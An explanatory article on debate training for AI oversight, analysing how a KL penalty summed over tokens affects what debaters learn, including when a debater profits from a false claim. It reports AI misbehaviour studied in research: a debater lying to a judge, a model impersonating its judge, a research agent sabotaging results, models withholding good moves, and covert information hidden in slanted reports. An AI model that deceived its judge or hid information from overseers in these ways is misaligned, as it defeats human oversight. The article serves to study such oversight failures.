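# How transcript length and an accumulating KL penalty shape incentives in debate training

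## Debate training and the penalty for leaving a reference model

AI safety via debate is a method for training language models on questions that their supervisors cannot settle alone. Two models argue before a judge, who picks a winner, and training makes the winning way of arguing more likely. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate*, and researchers have since trained debaters on reading comprehension and competition mathematics. In reinforcement learning on language models, the reward commonly includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. This penalty usually accumulates with each token, while a debate receives one verdict regardless of length.

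In a debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They take turns making statements up to a limit, and then a judge, who can be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides who won. Everything a debater says in one turn is a speech, and all the speeches in order make up the transcript. Each debater receives a reward between 0 and 1. For *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters at Google DeepMind and had a model judge each transcript eight times. If six of the eight votes went to one debater, that debater received 0.75 and its opponent 0.25. Because one debater's gain is the other's loss, each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

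In an invented example, a traveller has a meeting in another city at three o'clock and asks which train to catch. Debater A recommends the 12:10, which arrives at 2:20. Debater B recommends the 12:40, which arrives at 2:35 and costs half as much. A judge who stopped reading here would probably side with B. In its second speech, A points out that the 12:40 does not run on Saturdays, and the meeting is on a Saturday. B speaks last. Honest play means arguing only for what the debater has reason to believe true and conceding sound objections, so if B knows that A is right, an honest B concedes and loses. B could instead claim, falsely, that a summer timetable with Saturday trains began last week. A four-speech debate ends there, and a judge without a timetable has to guess. In a fifth speech, A could quote the summer timetable's start date.

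### Why the truth might have an edge

Irving and colleagues base the method on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". B's invented timetable must fit everything else the judge may learn, while A needs only one fact that contradicts it. If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth at every Nash equilibrium, meaning any pair of strategies where neither debater gains by switching alone. They also expect a debate to be far shorter than its subject, because it follows a single line of objection and reply. They compare this to Go, where the best opening move depends on all possible games, yet one game between strong players gives evidence about which move is best.

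They acknowledged that the claim is empirical. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) points out that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as a flaw, and judges vary considerably in how well they do this. For *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran debates between models that had not been trained to debate. Human judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance (p = 0.068). The mixed results for AI judges matter because training needs far more verdicts than people have time to give.

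*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what debate training would have to achieve to support a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The case concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. Once the agent is as capable as its supervisors or more so, they can no longer grade its work efficiently, and their feedback may reward work that only looks right. Debate training rewards an opponent of similar ability for finding flaws in the work, which gives the supervisors something they can grade.

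The sketch depends on four claims. Training must bring the debaters close to an equilibrium of the game, and near that equilibrium their answers must almost always be correct. The answers must stay correct once the system is in use, which the sketch tries to ensure by continuing to train. And the remaining errors must be too few to cause unacceptable harm. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make the case strongly. One gap is the obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can locate with a feasible amount of computation. Another is a model that avoids trying certain good moves so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues also define honesty as outputting correct answers, which is narrower than honest play because a debater could open with a correct answer and then defend it with a bad argument.

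### The reference model and the price of leaving it

A language model writes a speech one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Before training, developers freeze a copy of the model and keep it as the reference model. The usual measure of how far the trained model has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a penalty on it as the most popular form of regularisation in this kind of training as of 2026. Writing π for the trained model's probabilities and ρ for the reference model's, the definition is

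KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / ρ(y)],

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y. It is the average log-ratio of the two probabilities over what the trained model actually writes. The natural logarithm gives a result in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and the result is zero when the two models behave identically.

As a simplification, B's last speech in the train debate can either concede or contest. If the reference model concedes 80% of the time in such positions and the trained debater contests 80% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.8 · ln(0.8/0.2) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.8), or 0.83 nats. If the reference model conceded 99% of the time, the same trained behaviour would give a divergence of 3.19 nats. The divergence is largest when the trained model often produces outputs that the reference model almost never does. Strengthening an existing habit produces less divergence. A debater that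 moved from conceding 80% of the time to always conceding would diverge by only 0.22 nats.

The penalty coefficient β converts nats into reward. At β = 0.1 the switch from mostly conceding to mostly contesting costs 0.083, so it pays only if it raises the expected win reward by more than that. Training then maximises

expected win reward − β · KL(π‖ρ).

Against a fixed opponent, this objective has an exact solution, which Lambert derives for the general case. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each output by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. If contesting wins 60% of the time and conceding wins 10%, a smaller β preserves less of B's habit of conceding. At β = 0.5, the odds of contesting grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, and B goes from contesting 20% of the time to 40%. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 148 and B contests 97% of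 the time.

Two further consequences are derived from the objective by arithmetic, not measured. The win reward cannot exceed 1, so it cannot offset the penalty for departing from the reference model by more than 1/β nats over a debate. At β = 0.1, this limit is ten nats.

The penalty also affects the safety-case sketch, whose argument depends on debaters playing close to their best strategies. A debater can reach an equilibrium of the penalised game without learning a winning rebuttal, because the added penalty would exceed the added reward. The win reward it misses can be as large as β times the KL divergence of the better strategy from the reference model. If that divergence is five nats and β is 0.1, the debater may miss up to half of the total reward.

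### What the anchor protects

Developers accept this drawback because an unrestrained model tends to over-optimise. Lambert's examples are repeated text, sudden changes of language, and mathematical reasoning that one can follow but that leads to an extremely wrong answer. A debate judge is also an imperfect source of reward, and some speeches that exploit the judge's weaknesses are ones the reference model would hardly ever write. For example, Kenton and colleagues saw a model they trained without an opponent start to write text impersonating the judge. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives a similar reason for its choice of β, which is to lower the risk of a degenerate solution. Staying close to the reference model also seems to preserve older skills. Lambert reports work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which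 KL divergence from the starting model closely tracked the forgetting of earlier tasks (R² = 0.96).

The KL penalty depends only on how far the trained model's behaviour departs from the reference model's, so it penalises a change towards honesty as much as an equally large change away from it. If the labels in the two-option example are swapped, the reference model contests sound objections 80% of the time, and training would make it concede them 80% of the time. The penalty is still 0.83 nats, but it now falls on honest play. The penalty therefore protects honesty only to the extent that the reference model is already honest in the debates at hand.

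That is far from guaranteed. Before training against a judge, Arnesen and colleagues fine-tuned their model on transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. Their format assigns the wrong answer to one of the two sides, so a starting model that has learned the format well has learned to defend falsehoods. Carro and colleagues had roughly the reverse problem. Their debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, which its developer had tuned to be truthful. The researchers worried that the two sides would drift towards a shared position, so they added an instruction to argue consistently for the assigned stance. In debate training, such an instruction would also change the reference model's behavior, provided that model reads the same prompt as the debater.

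A reference model that learned to argue from four-speech transcripts may concede gracefully in a fourth speech but behave quite differently in a twentieth. The KL penalty would still keep the debater close to the reference model's behaviour in that twentieth speech.

### Why debates might need to be long

The case for long debates comes from complexity theory. Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. Without help, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. After one speech from a capable model, it can also answer those in NP, where answers may be hard to find but are easy to check. Each further exchange lets it answer harder questions. If the number of speeches can grow polynomially with the question's size, then under perfect play the judge can answer every question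 in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and any amount of time.

Counting primes shows how rounds of debate can reduce a hard question to one the judge can check. Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰ and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves is also false, and Bob says which. They split that half in the same way, and after about a hundred splits a single number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. But the debate takes about two hundred speeches, and Alice must be truthful in all of hers.

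Later protocols reduce the judge's work more than the debaters'. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind, which breaks a computation into steps and aims to consult human judgement only a few times. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues have one debater write out every step of a computation while the other points to a single wrong step. For a logic circuit with a million gates, the judge reads about 23 bits and the first debater writes a million bits. A KL penalty applies to what the debaters write, so having the judge read less does not reduce it.

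Long transcripts also cause problems. Irving and colleagues consider a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. They say the method has failed if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analyse a protocol with one round for each step of a computation. They prove that a debater can slant each report slightly, still win, and pass on an amount of hidden information proportional to the number of rounds.

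Experiments have used much shorter debates than these. Arnesen and colleagues trained on debates of four speeches. Kenton and colleagues used one to three speeches and limited critiques and rebuttals to 150 words. The research group Arcadia Alignment, which selects the best of many sampled speeches to approximate training with less compute, also used one to three. Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters, but their debates still had only six speeches of up to 100 words each.

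The debates used in training so far are much shorter than those for which the theory promises most. The verdict is worth at most 1 at either length, so at β = 0.1 a debater gains no advantage from diverging from the reference model by more than ten nats in total. Those ten nats are spread over two speeches in a four-speech debate and about a hundred in the prime-counting debate. This raises the question of which changes in behaviour incur too large a penalty to be learned, which incur only a small penalty at any length, and which group honest play belongs to.

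## How a per-token penalty adds up over a transcript

There are far too many possible speeches to compute the KL divergence between two models' speeches directly, so training code estimates it from the speeches the debater writes. In the implementation that Lambert describes, the code adds up the log-probabilities that each model gave to the tokens, then subtracts the reference model's total from the trained model's. Averaged over many speeches, the difference approaches the KL divergence. This follows from an identity called the chain rule, which also determines how the penalty changes as a debate gets longer.

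### From tokens to a whole speech

A speech y consists of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Write hₜ for everything the model has read and written before token t. The probability of the speech is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given what came before. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln[π(y) / ρ(y)] = Σₜ ln[π(yₜ | hₜ) / ρ(yₜ | hₜ)].

The KL divergence is the average of the left-hand side over the speeches that the trained model writes. On the right, take one position hₜ and average over the tokens the trained model might write next. By definition, this gives the KL divergence between the two models' next-token probabilities at that position, or KLₜ for short. Averaging over the positions as well gives the chain rule:

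KL(π‖ρ) = E[Σₜ KLₜ].

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) takes the two-variable version of the identity from Cover and Thomas's textbook on information theory, and *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) writes out the proof for language models. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) states the identity for speeches of random length, and *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) handles the same case by counting the end-of-text marker as one more token. The choice to stop or continue therefore contributes to the divergence like any other token choice. If the reference model would end its speech at some point 90% of the time and the debater always continues, that choice alone adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the debater's divergence.

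The E in the formula is an average over the trained debater's own debates, so each departure is weighted by how often the debater reaches the position where it occurs. In the train debate, B needs its invented summer timetable only if A mentions Saturdays. If A mentions them in one debate out of ten, B's false reply adds a tenth as much to the penalty as it would if A always mentioned them.

### Why the opponent's tokens drop out

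A transcript also contains the opponent's speeches, and the probability of the whole transcript is the product of two sets of factors:

P(transcript) = [product over A's tokens of π_A(token | transcript so far)] × [product over B's tokens of π_B(token | transcript so far)].

Suppose A is in training and B's policy, its rule for choosing what to write, stays fixed. A's KL divergence over the debate compares the distribution of transcripts that trained A produces with B against the distribution that A's reference model produces with the same B. B's tokens contribute the same factors to a given transcript's probability in both cases, so those factors cancel in the ratio and only the factors from A's tokens remain. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) proves that the divergence between whole conversations equals the expected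 sum of the model's own divergences at each turn. The proof covers a model that converses with any outside party, such as a student it teaches.

B still affects A's penalty, because B's speeches determine which positions A has to answer, and some answers require larger departures from the reference policy than others.

The identity also requires every token to count equally. Reinforcement learning often multiplies later rewards by powers of a discount factor γ below 1, so they count less. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, point out that the token-by-token penalty matches the penalty on the complete text when γ = 1, the only value they use for language models. With γ = 0.99 per token, the weights of all the tokens in a debate would total at most 100, so a small change at every token would add up to about the same penalty over 1,600 tokens as over 400. But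 the reward for the verdict would also shrink, to only 1.8% of its original weight after 400 tokens, which is a good reason not to discount a debate in this way.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which the score comes only at the end of the text. If training credits each token with every reward and penalty that follows it, the debater learns to weigh an early claim against the total KL penalty for defending it later.

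Some training code may not apply the full summed penalty, which is β times the KL divergence added over all the debater's tokens. Tang and Munos describe two errors that they believe affect several open-source projects. One is to differentiate the sampled log-ratio as if it were an ordinary loss. The resulting gradient averages to zero, so on average it doesn't pull the debater towards the reference model. The other is to add up correct gradients for the individual tokens while ignoring how each token changes the divergence of later ones. A debater trained this way could open with a claim that the reference model would be unlikely to keep defending, and the penalty on later tokens that defend the claim would not discourage the debater from making it. The calculations below assume that training applies the full penalty.

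### The most a debater can afford

Let W(π) be the debater's expected win reward against a fixed opponent, and W(ρ) the reward its reference model would get against the same opponent. The reference model pays no penalty. If the trained debater does at least as well on the penalised objective, then

W(π) − β · KL(π‖ρ) ≥ W(ρ),

and rearranging gives

KL(π‖ρ) ≤ [W(π) − W(ρ)] / β.

The debater's total KL divergence from the reference model can therefore be at most the reward it gains over that model, divided by β. This limit is tighter than the earlier one of 1/β when the reference model already wins some debates, because the debater then has less to gain. With β = 0.05 and a reward between 0 and 1, the limit is 20 nats if the reference model always loses and 10 nats if it wins half the time.

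Because the ceiling does not depend on length, a ceiling of 20 nats allows an average of 0.05 nats per token over 400 tokens and 0.0125 over 1,600. If the reference model were evenly split between two words at every token, the debater could choose one of them 66% of the time at 0.05 nats per token and 58% of the time at 0.0125, so quadrupling the length halves the possible shift away from an even split.

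The best policy under the penalty never exceeds the ceiling. This follows from an identity in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), under which any other policy scores below the best one by β times its KL divergence from the best one. Since a divergence is never negative, the reference model cannot score higher than the best policy. The identity also implies that the best policy stops short of the ceiling. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, B went from contesting 20% of the time to 97%, which raised its expected win reward by 0.39. The ceiling for that gain is 3.9 nats, and B's KL divergence from the reference model is 1.5 nats. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) derives a similar bound, the maximum reward over a coefficient plus a further term, for a method that steers a model during generation without changing its weights.

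A model can exceed the ceiling partway through training, because it may not yet be doing better than its reference model. It can also fall far short, because training has to sample a good move before it can reinforce it. Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States*, report a worst-case result by Foster and colleagues that the number of samples needed grows at least as fast as the smaller of two quantities: the largest factor by which the best policy raises the probability of any response, and exp(maximum reward/β). With a maximum reward of 1 and β = 0.05, the exponential is about 485 million. A debater might therefore never find a 20-nat departure from the reference model, even if the reward would offset the penalty.

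### One false claim and one style

Suppose β = 0.05 and each debater gives four speeches of 100 tokens. Each debater's penalty then adds up over the 400 tokens it writes. In a longer version of the same debate, with more speeches or longer ones, the penalty adds up over 1,600 tokens.

B's invented timetable is a single claim that B could word in many ways. The chain rule separates the choice of claim from the choice of wording. The probability of a claim is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, use the same kind of sum for software agents, adding up the probabilities of all the texts that trigger the same action, such as a click on a particular button.

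Suppose the reference model would make the false claim 1% of the time, and the trained B always makes it, in much the same words the reference model would have used. The divergence is ln(1/0.01), or 4.6 nats, and the penalty is 0.23. Adding up the divergence token by token gives the same total. If the reference model has a 5% chance of starting a sentence about a new timetable and then a 20% chance of adding that it includes Saturday trains, the divergence is 3.0 nats at the first point and 1.6 at the second. If B made the claim only half the time, the total divergence would be 1.6 nats and the penalty would be 0.08.

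Suppose B also learns an emphatic style, with more "clearly" and "without question" and fewer qualifications, and that this adds an average of 0.02 nats of KL divergence per token. This is a slight change, like choosing the stronger of two equally likely words 60% of the time. Over 400 tokens, it adds up to 8 nats.

| Departure | Each debater writes 400 tokens | Each debater writes 1,600 tokens |
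|---|---|---|
| False claim, always made | 4.6 nats, penalty 0.23 | 4.6 nats, penalty 0.23 |
| Emphatic style throughout | 8 nats, penalty 0.40 | 32 nats, penalty 1.60 |
| Ceiling for a reward of at most 1 | 20 nats, penalty 1.00 | 20 nats, penalty 1.00 |

In the longer debate, the total penalty for the style is larger than the reward for any win. Even a style that turned certain defeat into certain victory would lower the total reward after 1,000 tokens, and one that raised the expected win reward by 0.25 would lower it after 250. The penalty for the false claim is 0.23 at either length, so making the claim increases the expected total reward whenever it adds more than 0.23 to the expected win reward.

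The claim is a concentrated departure, made at one decisive point, while the style is a spread departure, made in small amounts at every token. Because the penalty is summed over tokens, lengthening a debate increases the total penalty for spread departures but not for concentrated ones.

That penalty stays the same only if the reference model, given a transcript containing the false claim, would defend it. Suppose instead that the reference model would retract the claim in half of its replies to A's challenges. B would then incur another ln 2, or 0.69 nats, each time it defended the claim against a challenge. Twelve extra challenges in a longer debate would add 8.3 nats, almost twice the penalty for the claim itself.

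Honest play can involve a concentrated departure from the reference model, such as conceding one decisive objection, or a spread-out one, such as being careful at every step. In the prime-counting debate, Alice has to give correct counts in about a hundred speeches. If her reference model gets each of them right 90% of the time, always getting them right adds 10.5 nats of KL, which reduces her reward by 0.53 at β = 0.05. If it gets each right 80% of the time, the KL is 22 nats, which is over the ceiling, so a debater trained under this penalty would do better to accept some errors, even if a single one lost the debate.

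### Evidence from outside debate

These penalties are calculated from invented probabilities. Only measurement can show whether trained models actually concentrate their departures from the reference model in a few tokens, and the closest measurements come from tasks other than debate.

*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, one trained model's next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions, and another's at more than 98%. Inserting a small fraction of the trained model's tokens as the original model wrote progressively recovered the trained model's gains. Inserting a similarly small number of the original model's tokens into the trained model's text removed those gains. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate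 given texts, changed many more positions.

The KL penalty cannot fully explain this pattern, because the model with the 83% figure was trained without one. The measure also makes it easy to overlook small departures spread over many tokens. The team used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence that never exceeds ln 2. A KL divergence of 0.02 nats corresponds to a Jensen–Shannon divergence of roughly 0.005, and the team's sample of low-divergence tokens includes everything below 0.01. The emphatic style could therefore appear only in such tokens and still add up to a penalty of 0.40 over 400 of them.

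Safety training also seems to concentrate its departures from the original model in a few tokens. According to *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026), training a model to refuse harmful requests mainly changes the first few tokens of its reply. Once a reply begins as a refusal, the original model would already continue it as one.

In *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher, with a reward for positive sentiment in the student's replies. They limited its total KL divergence from the reference model to 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token chat. With the 20-nat limit, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student tended to fall silent as well, and an empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns, because after several silent turns the reference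 model was also likely to continue with silence. When they lengthened the chat without raising the limit, the average divergence per token fell, but silence became more common with the 20-nat limit and stayed about as common with the 10-nat limit. They advise developers to consider total KL divergence rather than the amount per token.

The experiment supports the claim that a concentrated departure can last through a longer conversation while adding little KL. It is weaker evidence about what a debater would choose, because the teacher had a hard KL cap instead of a penalty per nat. The teacher was also rewarded for every reply, so a longer chat offered more reward, unlike a longer debate.

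### When both debaters are learning

In debate training the opponent usually changes as well. Write W_A and W_B for the debaters' expected win rewards, which add up to 1. If each side pays for its own tokens, the objectives are

J_A = W_A − β · E[Σ over A's tokens of KLₜ]

J_B = W_B − β · E[Σ over B's tokens of KLₜ].

Each debater maximises its own objective given the other's current policy. *Fast Rates in α-Potential Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026) uses this setup for games with any number of players. The opponent's tokens still cancel, because we are comparing two versions of A against the same B.

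The theoretical literature often uses a zero-sum version, in which A's objective also includes B's penalty as a bonus. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) describes this version for games where each player writes a single response, and there it has exactly one equilibrium. The bonus is harmless in those games because A cannot influence how far B departs from its reference model, but in a debate A can. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the zero-sum version to games of several steps, where each player's future value includes the other's future penalties. A debater trained on it would have a reason to steer its opponent towards positions where good replies incur large penalties. If A raised an objection that B could answer only with a 4.6-nat departure, A would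 gain 0.23 even if B's answer was correct and won the debate. Giving each debater only its own penalty removes this bonus, but the game is then no longer zero-sum, so the proof of a single equilibrium does not carry over.

Competition between equally matched debaters lowers the limit on each one's total KL divergence over a transcript. At an equilibrium where each debater expects a win reward of 0.5, either could return to its reference model and receive at least 0. Neither debater's total KL divergence can therefore exceed 0.5/β, which is 10 nats at β = 0.05.

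Both debaters can also be penalized for departures that cancel out. Suppose they must adopt the emphatic style fully or not at all, and that using it against a plain speaker raises the expected win reward from 0.5 to 0.65. If each gives one 100-token speech, the penalty for the style is 0.10, so both adopt it. Each then wins half the time and nets 0.40. That is less than the 0.50 each would get if both spoke plainly, but if only one dropped the style, it would get 0.35. With four such speeches each, the penalty is 0.40, and each debater does better without the style whatever the other does.

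## When the summed penalty shortens arguments and when it does not

Although the KL penalty adds up over tokens, it does not by itself shift the best policy toward shorter speeches. Under that policy, two speeches that earn the same reward keep the relative odds the reference model gave them, even if one is ten times as long. Actual training can still put pressure on length, but that pressure comes from the limits of neural networks and details of the training code, and some of it favours longer speeches.

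### The best policy is neutral about length

Take a debater that gives a single speech y and receives an expected win reward R(y) for it. Training maximises

Σ π(y) · R(y) − β · Σ π(y) · ln[π(y) / ρ(y)],

with the constraint that the probabilities π(y) sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) solves this in a few lines, using a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero gives

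R(y) − β · (ln[π(y) / ρ(y)] + 1) + λ = 0.

Only R(y), π(y) and ρ(y) differ between speeches. Solving for π(y) gives the exact solution described earlier,

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp(R(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Dividing the formula for one speech by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [ρ(y₁) / ρ(y₂)] · exp([R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β).

The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each speech by exp(R/β) and divides by a normalizing constant Z, so length matters only through its relationship with the reward R. Suppose the reference model writes a 100-token speech 70% of the time and a 400-token speech 30% of the time. If both win equally often, the trained debater keeps the 70–30 split. If the long speech wins 5 percentage points more often, then at β = 0.05 its odds grow by a factor of e, and the debater chooses it 54%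 of the time. If the short speech has that advantage instead, the long one's share falls to 14%. Average speech length changes by Cov(L, exp(R/β)) / Z, where L is a speech's length and the covariance is over the reference model's speeches. Average length therefore rises only if longer speeches tend to win more, and falls only if they tend to win less.

The long speech has four times as many terms in its penalty, but the terms are smaller. Taking logarithms of the solution gives ln[π*(y)/ρ(y)] = R(y)/β − ln Z, so the log-ratios of a speech's tokens add up to a total that depends only on its reward. A formula from Brown and colleagues shows how that total is divided among the tokens. It gives every unfinished speech a value V, which is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/β) over all the ways the reference model might finish. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of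 each next token by exp([V after the token − V before it]/β). A token that leaves the value unchanged keeps its reference probability, so even three hundred such tokens add nothing to the penalty. The same rule applies to the marker that ends a speech.

For a debate with several speeches and a fixed opponent, the calculation starts at the last speech and works backwards. At the opponent's turns, the value is the plain average over the opponent's possible replies, because the debater cannot change their probabilities. Two moves that lead to equal values still keep their reference odds.

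In the train debate, suppose the reference model makes the false claim about the timetable 1% of the time and the claim adds 0.2 to B's chance of winning. At β = 0.05, the odds of B making the claim grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so the best policy makes it 36% of the time. These figures are the same whether the speech is 100 tokens or 1,000. If the claim added 0.4 instead, the best policy would make it 97% of the time. A longer debate can change these figures by changing how much the claim affects the verdict. If the extra length gave A time to cast doubt on the timetable and halved the claim's benefit to 0.1, B would make the claim 7% of the time instead of 36%.

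The same solution shows how far the best policy stays below the earlier ceiling on KL divergence, the gain in win reward divided by β. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the gain depends on the sum of the divergences in both directions. In the notation used here,

gain in win reward = β · [KL(π*‖ρ) + KL(ρ‖π*)].

The unused part of the ceiling is therefore KL(ρ‖π*). B's false claim raises its expected win reward by 0.069, so the ceiling is 1.38 nats. B uses 0.99 nats, which leaves KL(ρ‖π*) = 0.39 nats.

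*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) considers a model that earns a reward when its final answer agrees with the majority of its sampled answers. The paper concludes that a token-by-token penalty favours changing the few tokens of the answer over changing the reasoning. This is an argument for concentrated changes, but it does not show that the penalty favours brevity, because the reasoning can stay as long as before.

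### What can make brevity pay

The derivation assumes that training can set the probability of each token separately. A neural network uses the same weights at every position, so a change that helps at one point may also affect the rest of the speech. Suppose this side effect adds k nats of KL per token throughout the debater's speeches without helping it win. Each additional token then reduces the total reward by βk, and the best policy multiplies the reference odds of writing L tokens by a further exp(−kL). If the reference model's total length in a debate is roughly normal with standard deviation σ, this lowers the average by kσ² tokens. With k = 0.005 and σ = 100, the debater writes 50 fewer tokens on average.

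The coefficient β cancels out of this result because it scales both the penalty for the leaked habit and the penalty for changing the length. In practice, a larger β would probably also reduce the leak. The leak may be small, since Alibaba's Qwen team found that reinforcement learning on mathematics left most next-token probabilities almost unchanged.

Discounting favors shorter arguments even without a KL penalty. With a discount factor of 0.999 per token, a debater that wins half the time gains 0.035 in expected reward by making the same case in 300 tokens instead of 400. If a loss scored below zero, a debater likely to lose would instead benefit from a longer argument, because the negative score would be discounted more.

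*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a related effect in proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO averages its loss over the tokens of a response, so training favours longer responses when the final reward is negative, because they have a smaller loss, and shorter ones when it is positive. In a run with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the loss fell steadily as responses grew. A debate experiment that used PPO could show the same trend, which should not be attributed to the KL penalty.

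Noise in the KL estimate affects length less predictably. The usual log-ratio estimate, called K1, is right on average but varies from speech to speech. For a small departure of k nats per token, its variance grows by about 2k with each token. The emphatic style from the earlier example departs by 0.02 nats per token, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 4 nats over 400 tokens and 8 over 1,600. At β = 0.05, the noise in the reward has a standard deviation of 0.2 in the shorter debate and 0.4 in the longer one, while the verdict is worth at most 1.

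This matters most for algorithms that score each response against others in a group. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *ARES*, a method for training models that reason about images and text, calculate how much a penalty in the reward adds to the variance of those scores. With N responses in a group, the addition is

(1 − 1/N) · (β² · Var(KL estimate) − 2β · Cov(other reward, KL estimate)).

If the covariance is near zero, as is reportedly common, the emphatic style's noise adds 16% to the variance of a coin-flip verdict over 400 tokens, and 64% over 1,600. The noise averages to zero, so it does not consistently favour short speeches. But training sees a limited number of debates, and the longest speeches tend to get the most extreme penalties, so length may drift for reasons unrelated to winning.

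### Penalties in the reward and in the loss

Developers can subtract the KL penalty from the reward, as is traditional with PPO, or add it to the loss that training minimises. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several responses to the same prompt, made the second option popular. The choice determines whether a debater gets credit for stopping early.

With the penalty in the reward, each token's log-ratio acts as a small negative reward, and every choice takes the blame for the penalties that follow it. In the version that Tang and Munos recommend for reducing noise, token t contributes

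(Σ from s = t onwards of ln[π(yₛ | hₛ) / ρ(yₛ | hₛ)]) · ∇ ln π(yₜ | hₜ)

to the gradient of the KL divergence. Suppose a debater is about to write another 100 tokens in the emphatic style. Ending the speech now avoids 2 nats, or 0.10 of reward at β = 0.05, and training credits the end-of-speech marker with the saving.

When the KL penalty is in the loss, the code differentiates the KL estimate at each position the debater has reached. The gradient moves the next-token probabilities there towards the reference model's. These include the probability of stopping, which moves towards the reference model's regardless of the penalties that would follow if the debater continued. Stopping therefore gets no credit for avoiding the 2 nats of later penalty.

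The best policy is neutral about length, even though a debater can get credit for stopping. A debater can always continue as the reference model would, at no penalty. The best policy departs from the reference model only where doing so gains enough win reward to cover the penalty, so stopping early would lose at least as much win reward as it saved in penalties. Stopping early raises total reward when the later tokens would incur penalties without helping the debater win, as with a leaked habit. The placement of the penalty therefore affects length mainly in imperfectly trained debaters, including any debater partway through training.

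The effect of placement also depends on the estimator. The main alternative to K1 is K3, which adds ρ/π − 1 to the log-ratio at each token. This term averages to zero, and it makes the estimate less noisy and never negative. Both estimators give the right KL divergence on average, but their gradients can be wrong. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tried all four combinations of placement and estimator on mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model.

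| Estimator and placement | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Biased towards the opposite divergence, KL(ρ‖π), at each token | Stable |

Of the two stable arrangements, putting K1 in the reward produced more accurate models. At β = 0.05, the Qwen model's accuracy was a relative 6% higher than under the other arrangement on mathematics and 19% higher on science questions unlike the training data. For the Llama model, the relative gains were 16% and 4%. The comparison covered accuracy and stability, but not length. In a separate test on predicting the output of computer programs, training with no KL penalty did best.

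Using K3 in the loss is also neutral about length, but it would matter for honesty in debate. Tang and Munos show that, for a single choice, it changes the best policy to π(y) = β · ρ(y) / (λ − R(y)), where λ again makes the probabilities sum to one. Two choices with equal rewards still keep their reference odds. But suppose B decides at a single token whether to make its false claim, with the same reference probability of 1%, the same advantage of 0.2 and the same β of 0.05. By this formula, B makes the claim 75% of the time instead of 36%, so two developers could report the same β and train debaters that lie at very different rates. The rate rises because the opposite divergence is an average over what the reference model writes, so it mainly penalises a debater for abandoning the reference model's usual behaviour and barely penalises it for adopting a rare one.

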